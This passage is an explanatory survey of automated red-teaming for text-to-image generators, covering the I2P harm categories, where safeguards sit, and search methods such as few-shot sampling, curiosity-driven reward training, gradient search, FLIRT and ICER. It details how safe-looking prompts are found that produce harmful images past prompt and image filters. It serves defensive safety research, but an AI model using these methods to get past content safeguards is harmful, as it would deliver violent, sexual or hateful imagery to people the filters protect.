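# Automated red-teaming of text-to-image models with language-model and vision-language-model agents

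## Image generators, their safeguards and what a red-team test measures

A text-to-image model is a program that generates a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Some of these models, such as Stable Diffusion and FLUX, are open, meaning that anyone can download their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Others, such as Midjourney and the image generator in ChatGPT, run only on their makers' servers. Both kinds learn from enormous collections of captioned pictures. Collections taken from the web contain gore, pornography and hateful imagery, so models trained on them can generate such pictures too.

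Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before they do damage. For an image generator, this involves looking for prompts that lead to harmful pictures. People can do this by hand, but the work is slow and often distressing. Automated red-teaming instead uses a large language model (LLM), which reads and writes text, to search for these prompts, often together with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes both images and text and answers in text. The generator under attack is called the target model.

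### From a prompt and a seed to a picture

Most of the generators that researchers have red-teamed are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it gradually until a picture remains. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure for Stable Diffusion. A text encoder first converts the prompt into numbers. The program then fills a grid with random values determined by a single number, the seed. A neural network estimates which part of the grid is noise, and the program subtracts a little of that estimate. It repeats this step about fifty times, and then a decoder converts the cleaned grid into pixels.

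The prompt has its effect at every step. The network makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

estimate used = estimate without prompt + *s* × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

The factor *s*, the guidance scale, usually lies between 0 and 20. The larger it is, the harder the text pulls on the picture.

An image generator produces the same picture each time if the prompt, seed and settings stay the same. A new seed changes the starting noise, and so the picture. The difference can be large because a prompt mentions only a few of the things a picture must contain. The model fills in the rest, such as clothes, faces and what is happening in the background, from patterns in its training data. Schramowski and colleagues showed this with a short neutral phrase about the human body, changing only the country's name. Across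 fifty countries, 35% of the pictures on average showed nudity, but the figure for Japan was over 75%, and the training data had the same skew.

A prompt therefore has some probability of producing an unsafe picture, rather than a fixed outcome. If that probability is one in ten, someone who tries the prompt once will probably see nothing wrong, but someone who generates ten pictures has about a 65% chance of getting at least one unsafe picture.

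### The I2P list of harms

To measure how often Stable Diffusion produces inappropriate pictures, Schramowski and colleagues built a test set called Inappropriate Image Prompts, or I2P. They chose seven categories of harm and 26 search terms for them. For each term, they collected the prompts behind the top 250 results on Lexica, a public gallery of Stable Diffusion pictures. After removing duplicates, they had 4,703 prompts. They generated ten pictures from each prompt and counted a picture as inappropriate if either of two classifiers flagged it: Q16, which was trained on Americans' moral ratings of photographs, or NudeNet, which detects nudity. The table gives the share of inappropriate pictures for two versions of the model, both from 2022. The figures for version 2.0 come from the supplement to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023).

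| Category | What the search terms covered | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | hate | 40% | 44% |
| Harassment | mocking, bullying, threats | 34% | 40% |
| Violence | violent acts, suffering, humiliation | 43% | 44% |
| Self-harm | suicide, self-injury, eating disorders | 40% | 40% |
| Sexual | nudity, sexual acts | 35% | 29% |
| Shocking | bodily fluids, obscene gestures, profane subjects | 52% | 51% |
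| Illegal activity | theft, vandalism, drug use | 34% | 37% |
| Overall | | 39% | 40% |

A standard text classifier rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, so a filter for bad words would have let nearly all of them through. The 39% doesn't estimate what ordinary users receive, because the search terms picked out prompts whose pictures already resembled the harm in question. Q16 also raises many false alarms. Schramowski and colleagues put its false-alarm rate at about 9%, the overall level that remained after their strongest countermeasure.

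Most later work has borrowed the seven categories. *ART* (2024), a red-teaming system that focuses on ordinary users, sorts its prompts into them, and *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) still uses seven categories for a much newer kind of generator. Schramowski and colleagues did not present the list as complete. They limited it to images of tangible acts and warned that what people consider inappropriate varies between cultures and changes over time.

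### Where the safeguards sit

A developer can intervene during training, when the prompt arrives, or when the picture is finished.

One safeguard is to remove unsafe pictures from the training data. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, removed sexual material before training version 2.0. As the table shows, the sexual category fell by six points, while the other six categories barely changed or got worse, though the two versions also differ in other ways. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test. They trained the same model repeatedly on collections with different shares of unsafe pictures, then gave each copy 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones. The share of unsafe outputs was 26.4% when 9.6% of the training pictures were unsafe, and still 16.6% when none were. Removing every picture that any of four classifiers flagged lowered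 it only to 13.6%. Friedrich and colleagues attribute much of the remainder to the generator's ability to combine what it has learned, which would mean that a model can assemble a harmful scene from harmless parts. The gains from filtering are also fragile, since further training on a small set of entirely safe photographs raised the unsafe share of the cleanest model's outputs by 8.7 percentage points.

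Schramowski and colleagues' own remedy works during image generation. It adds a third noise estimate, conditioned on a list of harmful concepts, and steers the image away from those concepts. At its strongest setting, it cut the overall rate of inappropriate images on I2P from 39% to 9%.

In the prompt check, a classifier or an LLM reads the request before any image is generated and refuses it if it breaks the rules. This saves the compute needed to generate the image, but the check can use only the text, and a strict one also blocks harmless requests. *SPOT* (2026) found that two published prompt filters, LatentGuard and GuardT2I, frequently returned black images for everyday photo captions.

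The image check comes last. A classifier or VLM inspects the finished picture and can withhold it. Stable Diffusion ships with such a checker, but anyone running an open model can switch it off. Schramowski and colleagues found that Lexica's own generator returned pictures of the kind the checker withholds. Users of a closed service can't switch the check off. OpenAI checks both the prompt and the image, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that, in a test with prompts written to break OpenAI's rules, the two checks together caught 658 of the 685 pictures that violated policy.

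### Two questions and four outcomes

A red-team test can measure which unsafe images a hostile user could force the system to draw, and which ones an ordinary user might receive by accident. The two results may differ widely. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, safe prompts produced about 1% unsafe images whatever was in the training data, and the models differed only under adversarial prompts. Small rates still matter at scale. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its tools. If one in 100,000 were unexpectedly unsafe, users would receive 40,000 such images a week.

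Both questions turn on how the prompt relates to the picture, and there are four combinations.

| | Safe image | Unsafe image |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe prompt** | Normal use. A check that fires here blocks a harmless request. | The prompt check sees nothing wrong. Only training and the image check can help. |
| **Unsafe prompt** | The generator did not draw what the prompt asked for, or something softened the request on the way. | A plain request for harm succeeded. Either check could have stopped it. |

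A prompt counts as "safe" here if the chosen text classifiers do not flag it, regardless of the picture it produces or what its author intended. In *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) use "implicit" for prompts that read as harmless but produce harmful pictures, as opposed to explicit requests for harm. The distinction is not sharp, since some of the implicit prompts printed in the paper describe gore quite openly.

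A safe prompt that produces an unsafe image is the hardest combination to filter because there is no sign of harm until the picture exists. A developer could tighten the prompt check, but the prompts it would have to catch look like ones that millions of people type for good reasons. Those would be blocked too, which leads to *SPOT*'s black images. In OpenAI's figures, the prompt check would have caught 529 of the 685 violating pictures, leaving 156 from prompts it judged acceptable. By subtraction, the image check caught 129 of those and missed 27, all of which by definition belong in this cell of the table.

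### The test as a loop

Automated systems search for such prompts in rounds. One model, the writer, produces a prompt, and the target model generates an image from it. An image reader examines the image and suggests changes to the prompt, which the writer uses in its next attempt. A judge, which may be a classifier, a larger model or a person, labels the prompts and images as safe or unsafe.

Suppose umbrellas are forbidden. The text judge flags any prompt that mentions one, and the image judge flags any picture that contains one. The writer first asks for a street in a small town, and the target model draws it in sunshine, with no umbrellas. The image reader suggests wetter weather, so the writer asks for the same street on a rainy morning with people walking to work. In the new picture, three of them are carrying umbrellas. The prompt doesn't mention umbrellas, so the text judge passes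 it, but the image judge flags the picture, and the round counts as a success. The model added the umbrellas because rainy streets in its training data tend to have them.

Ma and colleagues put the same procedure in mathematical form. For a prompt *x* and the picture *i* generated from it, a function Φ(*x*, *i*) equals 1 if the prompt appears safe and the picture is harmful, and 0 otherwise. The writer chooses each prompt using all earlier prompts, pictures and feedback, to maximize the sum of Φ over a fixed number of rounds. They keep Φ separate from the model that gives the feedback. This matters because if the same model gives the feedback and the score, the writer may only be learning that model's mistakes. Changing the judge can also change the score considerably.

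The loop searches for innocent-looking prompts that produce bad results. Fifty rounds of deliberate improvement can prove that such a prompt exists, but the loop's scores don't measure how often a person would type it. That frequency hardly matters for hostile users, who can run the same search. Estimating how often accidents happen also requires a sample of what people actually ask for.

### How the generators of 2026 differ

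Most published scores are for models released between 2022 and 2024. Newer open models such as FLUX use flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion and also turns noise into a picture step by step, and they are not obviously safer. Friedrich and colleagues ran their prompts through 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026, and the share of unsafe pictures rose by about six percentage points a year. They leave the cause open, but most of the prompts were adversarial, so part of the rise may come from newer models following the text more faithfully.

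The closed products have changed more. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) introduced an image generator built into the language model itself. Unlike DALL·E, which the addendum describes as a diffusion model, the new generator is autoregressive, meaning that it produces a picture as a sequence of pieces, each dependent on those before it. Users already reached DALL·E through a language model, but the newsletter Interconnects argues that building the generator into the model gives a company more control over how the pictures fit the rest of the model's training.

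ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons about the request, and can search the web, before it generates an image. OpenAI trained this mode to turn a harmful request into a safe one. On the same adversarial prompts, 6.7% of its images violated policy before the prompt and image checks, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode. The checks caught 87.5% of the violations in thinking mode and 96.1% in standard mode, so in both modes slightly under 1% of all images violated policy and still got through.

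How much each safeguard contributes also depends on the kind of harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* covers two models, and for one of them, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 88% of adversarial prompts about hate led to a safe picture. For sexual content, only 10% did, and the checks blocked another 89%. Overall, 1.09% of the adversarial prompts led to an unsafe picture that the user would have seen.

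With Stable Diffusion, the tester's prompt went straight into the text encoder. When a language model rewrites the prompt first, a red-team result is harder to interpret, because the tester sees only the original prompt and the final image and cannot tell whether an unsafe detail came from the prompt, the rewriting or the image generation.

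## Earlier methods: searching for prompts with samples, rewards and gradients

Before researchers added vision-language models to the search loop, they looked for harmful prompts in three main ways. They sampled from prompts that had already worked, used rewards to train a language model to write prompts, or followed gradients computed inside the target model. Sampling and reward training were first used to test chatbots, where the judge scored a written reply instead of a picture but the procedure was otherwise the same.

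| Family | What changes during the search | What guides it | What the tester must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The examples shown to the writer | A judge's score for each past output | A pool of prompts with their scores |
| Reward training | The writer's weights | A judge's score, plus terms for fluency and novelty | A writer open to fine-tuning, and many thousands of queries to the target |
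| Gradient search | The words of one prompt | Gradients from the target's own network | The target's weights and a prompt to start from |

### Sampling from past prompts

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. Gopher also wrote the test questions. The researchers gave it the opening of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and had it continue until they had half a million different questions. A classifier then estimated the probability that the chatbot's reply to each one was offensive. Of these questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

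Stochastic few-shot generation puts those results to use. The program draws five questions from the pool, places them in the writer's input as the first items of the list, and has the writer add the next one. This is in-context learning: the writer's weights stay fixed, and only the examples change. The draw is random, which keeps the new questions varied, but it favors questions that worked. If *r* is the classifier's score for the reply to a question, then

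probability of drawing the question ∝ exp(*r* / *T*)

The temperature, *T*, sets how strongly a question's score affects its chance of being reused. Perez and colleagues used 0.1. At that temperature, a question with a score of 0.9 has a weight of e⁹ (about 8,100) and one with a score of 0.5 has a weight of e⁵ (about 148), so the first is about 55 times as likely to be reused. At a temperature of 1, it would be only about 1.5 times as likely, and the draw would be close to uniform.

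The rule can work even when few questions in the pool have succeeded. If 4% of the questions score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, about 99% of first draws at *T* = 0.1 would come from the successful 4%. But the rule helps little when there are no successes to draw from. If every score lies between 0.05 and 0.1, the best question is at most 1.65 times as likely to be drawn as the worst at that temperature, and lowering the temperature only makes the program repeat the highest-scoring failures.

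This weakness showed when Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) applied the method to image generators in *FLIRT*. They kept the temperature of 0.1 and replaced the text classifier's score with the average of two image scores, from Q16 and NudeNet. With a pool of 1,000 prompts, about a third of the new prompts made Stable Diffusion 1.4 produce an unsafe image, far fewer than with their own method. They attribute this to the pool being fixed before the few-shot stage begins, so that a new prompt that works very well never becomes an example for the next one.

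Perez and colleagues also measured how often the questions themselves were offensive. The rate was 2.3% for plain sampling, up to 19% for their reward-trained models, and 36% for paid human testers. In general, the methods that drew more offensive replies also produced more offensive questions. A search that rewards only harm in the output therefore tends to move away from safe prompts and towards ones that openly ask for harmful content.

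### Training a writer with rewards

Reinforcement learning adjusts the writer's weights. The writer produces a prompt, the target responds, and the judge scores the response. Training uses that score as a reward and makes high-reward prompts more probable. The tester doesn't need access to the target's internals, because the reward depends only on the target's output.

In Perez and colleagues' experiment, the most aggressively trained question-writing model drew offensive replies from the chatbot more than 40% of the time, over ten times the rate of plain sampling. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often drew an offensive reply, so the model learned to repeat that question.

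This collapse occurs because training aims to maximize the average reward. Suppose prompt A earns 0.95 on average and prompt B earns 0.90. A writer that produces both equally often averages 0.925, while one that produces only A averages 0.95, so training moves the writer toward producing only A. Even if both prompts earned 0.95, producing both would earn no more than producing one, and training would first reinforce whichever prompt the writer found first.

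Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, changed the reward so that repetition costs something. For a prompt *x* and the target's reply *y*, the writer is trained to maximize the average of

*R*(*y*) − *β* *D* − *λ* log *π*(*x*) + *B*₁(*x*) + *B*₂(*x*)

*R*(*y*) is the judge's score for the reply. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the writer's output has moved from that of the pretrained model it started as. Subtracting it keeps the prompts close to natural language. In the third term, *π*(*x*) is the probability that the writer gives to the prompt, so −log *π*(*x*) is larger for prompts it would rarely produce. This term is an entropy bonus that encourages randomness.

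The last two terms reward novelty by comparing the prompt with all the prompts the writer has produced during training. *B*₁ is the negative of a score called SelfBLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words the prompt shares with earlier ones. *B*₂ compares the prompts' meanings. A separate model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and *B*₂ falls as the embedding gets closer to those of earlier prompts. Both novelty terms have a weight of 1, the same as the judge's score, while *β* is 0.001 and *λ* is 0.01.

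Take prompts A and B again, and add a single novelty term that runs from −1 for an exact repeat to 0 for something entirely new. Once the writer has used A, repeating it gets a reward of 0.95 − 1 = −0.05. If B overlaps with A only slightly, with a novelty term of −0.3, it gets 0.90 − 0.3 = 0.60, so the writer now does better by switching to B. Once it has used B too, it has to find a different prompt.

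A writer can choose prompts at random without finding anything new, for example by picking among ten old prompts. When Hong and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of an ordinary reward-trained writer from 0.7 to 2.0, its prompts became more varied but were still far less varied than those of the curiosity-trained writer. Strengthening the penalty *D* also increased variety but led to fewer toxic replies.

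All the tests were on text models. The model that wrote the prompts was GPT-2, with only 137 million parameters. In one test, it was given the first four words of a film review and added a few more, and the target model continued the text. Curiosity training produced about as many toxic continuations as the other methods, from much more varied prompts. Against two models trained to follow instructions, its prompts were more varied and also drew more toxic replies.

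Hong and colleagues' most striking result involves the chat version of Llama 2, which had given no toxic replies in its developer's published test. Sixteen people who each tried for five minutes got no replies that the classifier rated above 0.5, but the trained prompt-writing model found 196 prompts that the classifier counted as successes. This result is harder to accept at face value, because several of the replies printed in the paper are merely clumsy refusals. In one, Llama 2 calls a question about what a child can do for a parent incoherent, and the classifier gives that reply an 85% probability of being toxic. The novelty terms push the prompt-writing model to find more of these classifier errors as well as more real failures.

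When the target is an image generator, the judge scores the picture instead. *ART* trained a curiosity-driven writer this way to compare with its own system. It objects that such a writer depends on its target and covers only the kind of harm that its detector recognizes. *ART* also classes the method among those that need gradients from the image generator "directly or indirectly", but the reward uses only the generator's output. The practical obstacle is the number of queries. Hong and colleagues' writers produced 40,000 to 100,000 prompts in training, and at five seconds a picture, even the smaller number would take more than two days on one machine.

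Prompts can also be worded completely differently and still produce nearly identical pictures, which neither *B*₁ nor *B*₂ would detect. *GenBreak* (2025), which trains a language model to test image generators, therefore adds a reward for variety among the pictures, measured with DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look.

Reward-trained writers are still prone to collapse, according to Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) in *Stable-GFlowNet*. Also working on text models, they instead train the writer to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. A prompt with a reward of 0.9 then appears three times as often as one with a reward of 0.3, and neither disappears. This resembles Perez and colleagues' sampling rule, except that the writer learns the preference during training and doesn't depend on a fixed pool. Turning rewards into probabilities requires the sum of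 the rewards of all possible prompts, which nobody can compute. Earlier versions estimated the sum, and the errors made training unstable. Kwon and colleagues compare prompts in pairs so that the sum cancels out, and their writer found 134 distinct attacks, compared with 17 for the earlier version.

### Following gradients

Sampling and reward training use only the target model's outputs, which *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of safety research on diffusion models, calls black-box access. Gray-box access also gives a tester the intermediate results of the denoising steps. Gradient search needs white-box access, which opens everything to the tester, including the weights.

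A gradient measures how much a result would change if each of the numbers behind it changed slightly. Developers use gradients to adjust a model's weights during training, but a gradient search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the prompt. Words can't be changed by small amounts, so the program slightly changes the numbers that represent them inside the model, in the direction that brings the result closer to the goal, and then picks the nearest real words.

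Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting4Debugging*, used this to test versions of Stable Diffusion with safeguards inside the model, including Schramowski and colleagues' method of steering away from harmful concepts. Their program needs the weights of the guarded model, an unguarded model for comparison, and a seed prompt, which they usually took from I2P. They kept only seeds that gave an unsafe picture on the unguarded model and safe ones on the guarded model. The program then alters the prompt to bring the guarded model's noise estimates closer to the unguarded model's. It makes 3,000 updates for each prompt.

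Chin and colleagues generated three pictures from each resulting prompt and counted a success if a classifier flagged any of them. Against a version of Stable Diffusion that developers had fine-tuned not to generate nudity, the two variants of the search succeeded on 47% and 51% of the seeds. A control that altered the seeds at random, without gradients, succeeded on 14%.

The evidence is weaker for the full range of I2P harms, which they tested on the strongest setting of Schramowski and colleagues' safeguard. The two variants succeeded on 22% and 26% of seeds, against 19% for the random control. The higher figure of 41% counts a seed if either variant succeeded, which gives the search twice as many attempts. Errors by Q16, the classifier used to judge most of these harms, may also explain much of the control's success. If Q16 wrongly flags about 9% of pictures, as Schramowski and colleagues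 estimated, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of three harmless pictures about 25% of the time.

Prompts found on one model sometimes work on another, so methods that need a model's weights can still produce prompts that work on closed products. Chin and colleagues took prompts about nudity that had succeeded on all four of their guarded models and tried them on commercial services. The prompts succeeded 31% of the time on Midjourney and 9% on DALL·E 3, in the versions available in early 2024. Developers testing their own models already have the weights, so they can use these methods directly.

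Gradient search is also slow, and its prompts can be unreadable because it chooses words for their effect on a score. Perez and colleagues avoided it because of the unreadable prompts, since they wanted to find failures that users might encounter. In *AutoPrompt*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead have a language model write the prompts for an image generator. They report that the prompts are readable and that the method is nearly a thousand times as fast as the methods they compared it with.

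### What the other systems start from

Comparisons often include three other systems. Groot (2024) needs only black-box access and has a language model rewrite openly unsafe prompts, but its reported success rates differ widely between papers. MMA-Diffusion (2023) needs gradients and unsafe prompts whose meaning the new prompts should preserve. SneakyPrompt (2023) repeatedly queries a black-box target and starts from prompts that a filter has blocked, although Ma and colleagues describe it as not using harmful seed prompts.

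A system that starts from a harmful request can show whether a determined user could get that request past the safeguards. It is poorly suited to finding harmful images that users produce by accident, because it searches only close to requests already known to be harmful. The starting list also limits the amount of testing. When *ART* compared its system with Groot, it had only 33 seeds, and therefore 33 test prompts, for each category of harm.

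### A score without an explanation

None of these methods includes a model that looks at the picture and explains what to change. The image classifiers only score it. In the umbrella example, a sunny street with no umbrellas might score 0.05. A sampling method would rarely reuse that prompt, and a reward-trained writer would become slightly less likely to produce it. Because the score doesn't show that the street is dry or that rain would help, both methods can find rainy streets only by chance. A gradient is more specific because it gives a direction for every word, but that direction is a list of numbers that have meaning only inside one network.

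The lack of an explanation matters most for safe prompts, where the harm appears only in the picture. Ma and colleagues make this objection to red-teaming agents that work only with text. The missing explanation also affects the developer who has to repair the model. A list of prompts and scores shows which requests went wrong, but *ART* points out that written advice from a model that reads the images also records how each prompt came about.

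## FLIRT and ICER: learning from a list of past successes

Perez and colleagues' sampling method first scores a large pool of prompts, then draws examples from it. FLIRT (Feedback Loop In-context Red Teaming), which Mehrabi and colleagues built at Amazon, combines the two stages. It starts with four human-written examples and checks whether to update the list after each image, so a prompt that works in one round can serve as an example in the next. ICER, a 2024 system, applies the same idea to a growing store of successes.

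### One round of FLIRT

GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, writes the prompts. It receives a task instruction followed by the four example prompts, and continues the pattern with a new one. The target model generates a picture from the new prompt. Q16 and NudeNet, the two classifiers that Schramowski and colleagues used on I2P, then each estimate the probability that the picture is unsafe.

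If both estimates are below 0.5, the prompt fails, and the writer normally tries again from the same four examples. If either is higher, the prompt counts as a success and becomes a candidate for the list. Mehrabi and colleagues compared four rules for updating the list.

- **First in, first out (FIFO).** The new success joins the end of the list and the oldest example drops out. After four successes, none of the human-written examples remain, and the prompts can drift away from their original purpose.
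- **Last in, first out (LIFO).** The new success replaces only the most recent arrival. Three of the four human-written examples stay for the whole run, which keeps the prompts on topic but limits how far the list can improve.
- **Scoring.** The new success can replace any of the four examples, but only if the list as a whole then scores higher.
- **Scoring-LIFO.** Only the most recent arrival can be replaced, and only if that raises the score. If the list has not changed for four rounds, the program replaces that example anyway.

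The weights of the prompt-writing model never change, and the target can be a black box, although some later papers dispute this. A run takes 1,000 rounds, which at five seconds per image is under an hour and a half of image generation, far less than reward training needs.

### The scoring rule

The score of a list *X* is a weighted sum of up to three objectives:

Score(*X*) = *λ*₁ *E*(*X*) + *λ*₂ *D*(*X*) + *λ*₃ *L*(*X*)

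*E* is effectiveness, the sum of the two classifiers' probabilities for each prompt's picture, so each prompt contributes between 0 and 2. *D* is diversity, the sum of (1 − similarity) over every pair of prompts in the list, where similarity is measured between the prompts' embeddings. *L* is low toxicity, the sum of (1 − toxicity) over the prompts. Perspective API, an online text classifier, provides the toxicity scores.

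After each success, the program scores the current list and the four lists it can make by replacing one old prompt with the new one. It keeps the list with the highest score.

Suppose again that the test is looking for umbrellas. The list contains a rainy street (effectiveness 1.5), a market in the monsoon (1.2), a golf course (0.9) and a garden party (0.8). The writer now produces a rainy avenue, which scores 1.4. Every pair of prompts has a dissimilarity of 0.8, except that the avenue and the street are nearly the same, at 0.1. With *λ*₁ = 1 and no toxicity term, these invented numbers give:

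| Candidate list | Effectiveness | Diversity | Score if *λ*₂ = 0.5 | Score if *λ*₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current list | 4.4 | 4.8 | 6.80 | **9.2** |
| Avenue replaces street | 4.3 | 4.8 | 6.70 | 9.1 |
| Avenue replaces market | 4.6 | 4.1 | 6.65 | 8.7 |
| Avenue replaces golf course | 4.9 | 4.1 | 6.95 | 9.0 |
| Avenue replaces garden party | 5.0 | 4.1 | **7.05** | 9.1 |

If only effectiveness counts, the avenue prompt replaces the garden party prompt, leaving half the list about rainy roads. The same happens at a diversity weight of 0.5. At a weight of 1, the loss of variety outweighs the gain in effectiveness, so the list doesn't change.

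Without the diversity term, the program only needs to check whether the new prompt scores higher than the weakest old one, instead of comparing whole lists.

### Effectiveness against repetition

Mehrabi and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on its own and with Schramowski and colleagues' safeguard at four strengths. They ran each rule with three sets of human-written seed prompts and averaged the results. The scoring rule used only the effectiveness term in this comparison. The table gives the results for the unguarded model and for the model with the safeguard at its strongest. The spread is the standard deviation across the seed sets.

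| Method | Unsafe, no safeguard | Spread | Unique prompts | Unsafe, strongest safeguard | Unique prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIFO | 54.2% | 8.9 | 40.3% | 46.7% | 47.3% |
| LIFO | 63.1% | 26.7 | 94.2% | 33.3% | 97.2% |
| Scoring | 85.2% | 13.5 | 57.1% | 41.0% | 88.8% |
| Scoring-LIFO | 69.7% | 17.9 | 97.3% | 34.6% | 96.8% |
| Few-shot sampling | 33.6% | 14.2 | 97.8% | 14.1% | 98.0% |

On the unguarded model, the scoring rule has by far the highest success rate, but its prompts become repetitive. Once the list contains several similar prompts that work, GPT-Neo continues the pattern with another one, which also scores well. Reward-trained writers collapse in much the same way, although no training takes place here.

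The best rule depends on whether repeated prompts count. If the uniqueness figure counts each different prompt once, the scoring rule produced about 571 different prompts in 1,000 rounds, so at most that many different prompts were unsafe. Scoring-LIFO had about 697 successes and at most 27 repeats, so it produced at least 670 different unsafe prompts. A developer who wants many different failures would therefore do better with scoring-LIFO, despite its lower success rate.

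Repetition was extreme when Mehrabi and colleagues replaced GPT-Neo with BLOOM, a language model with 3 billion parameters. Against the weakest setting of the safeguard, the scoring rule produced unsafe pictures 86.6% of the time, but only 3.9% of its prompts were unique, or about 39 in 1,000 rounds. In the GPT-Neo runs, adding the diversity term reduced this kind of repetition but made the attack somewhat less effective.

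### How much the seeds contribute

The large spreads in the table show that results depend heavily on the seed examples. LIFO has the largest spread on the unguarded model, as expected, because it never discards three of its four seeds. Rewriting one seed set at different levels of detail was enough to move the scoring rule's result between 69.5% and 93.2%.

Some of FLIRT's lead over few-shot sampling may come from its human-written seeds rather than its feedback loop. FLIRT started with four examples that people had written to produce unsafe images, while few-shot sampling built its pool from the instruction alone.

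In a separate experiment on the unguarded model, Mehrabi and colleagues varied how many of the four seeds led to unsafe pictures. The scoring rule succeeded more than 90% of the time when two did and more than 40% of the time when none did, so the loop can find failures without being shown any. But the 40% result is much closer to the sampling method's 33.6% than the headline figure is.

Many of the writer's prompts had little wording in common with any seed, according to Mehrabi and colleagues, who measured how much each new prompt overlapped with the nearest one. For comparison, they made 1,000 prompts by mechanically editing the seeds, for example by swapping words or removing sentences, and these stayed close to the originals.

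### Searching for safe prompts

The seed prompts describe harm openly, and so do most of the prompts FLIRT writes when effectiveness is the only objective. In a run on unguarded Stable Diffusion, Perspective API rated 82.7% of FLIRT's prompts as toxic. Adding the low-toxicity term with a weight of 0.5 reduced that to 6.7%, but it also reduced the share of unsafe images from 93.2% to 53.6%.

Despite the large fall, the second run was better for finding safe prompts that produce unsafe pictures. In the first run, only 17.3% of the prompts passed the toxicity check, so at most 17.3% could have been safe prompts that produced unsafe pictures. In the second, at least 46.9% of all prompts must have been of this kind, even if every toxic prompt also produced an unsafe picture.

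Results on the guarded models were mixed. With the weakest safeguard, adding the term cut the toxic share from 43.6% to zero and raised the success rate from 84.7% to 98.2%. Mehrabi and colleagues don't report how many of those prompts were unique, so the writer may have found a few that worked and repeated them. With the three stronger settings, the toxic share was already below 20%, and the term lowered the success rate by 9 to 17 percentage points.

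Perspective API detects abusive language, which a calm description of a bloody scene may not contain. A filter designed for image prompts might therefore still block some of the prompts that passed.

### Safeguards, transfer and classifier errors

FLIRT uses only the finished image, so it can test a generator together with its image checker. Starting from the same seed set, the scoring rule succeeded 86.3% of the time with Stable Diffusion's own checker on and 93.2% with it off. Scoring-LIFO succeeded 48.7% of the time with the checker on.

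Successful prompts also worked on other versions of the model, especially less protected ones. Between 87% and 99% of the prompts found on the four guarded versions also produced unsafe pictures on the unguarded one, but only 55% of those found on the unguarded version worked against the strongest safeguard. A developer with time for one search would therefore learn more by running it on the best-protected version.

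All these success rates rely on the same two classifiers that guide the search. To test whether classifier errors matter, Mehrabi and colleagues flipped a random share of the safety labels. The scoring rule's success rate was 89.0% with 5% of labels flipped and 77.6% with 20% flipped, and it remained the most effective of the rules. So FLIRT can tolerate random noise, but a real classifier's mistakes follow patterns. If Q16 consistently flags a certain kind of harmless picture, a prompt that produces such pictures will score well every time, stay on the list and lead to more prompts like it. Random flips can't reproduce this effect, because the next similar picture will probably get the correct label. Other teams have rerun FLIRT with their own judges and settings and reported quite different success rates.

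### What reaches the writer

GPT-Neo receives only an instruction and four example prompts. It doesn't receive a description of the picture, and it doesn't receive the score directly, because the program uses the score only to choose the examples.

Like the earlier methods, FLIRT therefore provides no explanation, and the writer gets even less information from failed prompts. A picture with an umbrella half hidden in a doorway might score 0.45, just short of the threshold, and a picture of an empty desert might score 0.01. FLIRT normally discards the prompts for both pictures, and the next attempt starts from the same list.

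This simplicity lets the tester replace the writer, the target or the classifiers without retraining anything. Mehrabi and colleagues applied the same loop to a text model by substituting a toxic-language classifier for the image classifiers. Scoring-LIFO then drew toxic replies 52.4% of the time, compared with 9.9% for few-shot sampling. Amazon has continued to develop the method, and its technical report on the Nova 2 models describes an upgraded version that tests in several languages and media. The company also adapted it for Nova 2 Omni, which can generate images.

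### ICER: a store of past rewrites

FLIRT's list holds only four examples, so a useful one is lost when another replaces it. *In-Context Experience Replay Facilitates Safety Red-Teaming of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) introduces ICER, which keeps its past successes and reuses them. "Experience replay" is a reinforcement learning term for storing past attempts and learning from them later. ICER does this through in-context learning, with an LLM writing the prompts.

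ICER stores prompts in pairs, each with the version before rewriting and the version after. This suits its task of rewriting a given seed prompt, whereas FLIRT's writer produces new prompts without having to preserve any particular request. Unlike a single successful prompt, a pair shows the writer what changed as well as what worked, so the writer can try a similar change on a different seed.

The store soon contains more pairs than are useful to show at once, so ICER has to choose among them. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, in which a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown odds must divide coins between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. The stored examples correspond to the slot machines.

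ICER does this with Thompson sampling. In the standard version, the program keeps a range of plausible success rates for each option, draws one value at random from each range and picks the option with the highest draw. The range runs from 0 to 1 for an untried option and narrows as the option builds up a record.

Suppose example A has led to a success in 8 of 10 uses, example B in 1 of 10, and example C is new. If the program starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, the value drawn for C will be higher than the value for A about 25% of the time. The value for B will be higher than the value for A about once in a thousand draws. The program therefore uses A most of the time, still tests C regularly, and rarely uses B.

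FLIRT keeps a prompt because its own picture scored well, even if the prompt never helps the language model find another successful one. A bandit method instead scores an example by the results of using it, so an example that repeatedly fails to produce new successes loses its place, however well its own picture scored.

### Keeping the meaning of the seed

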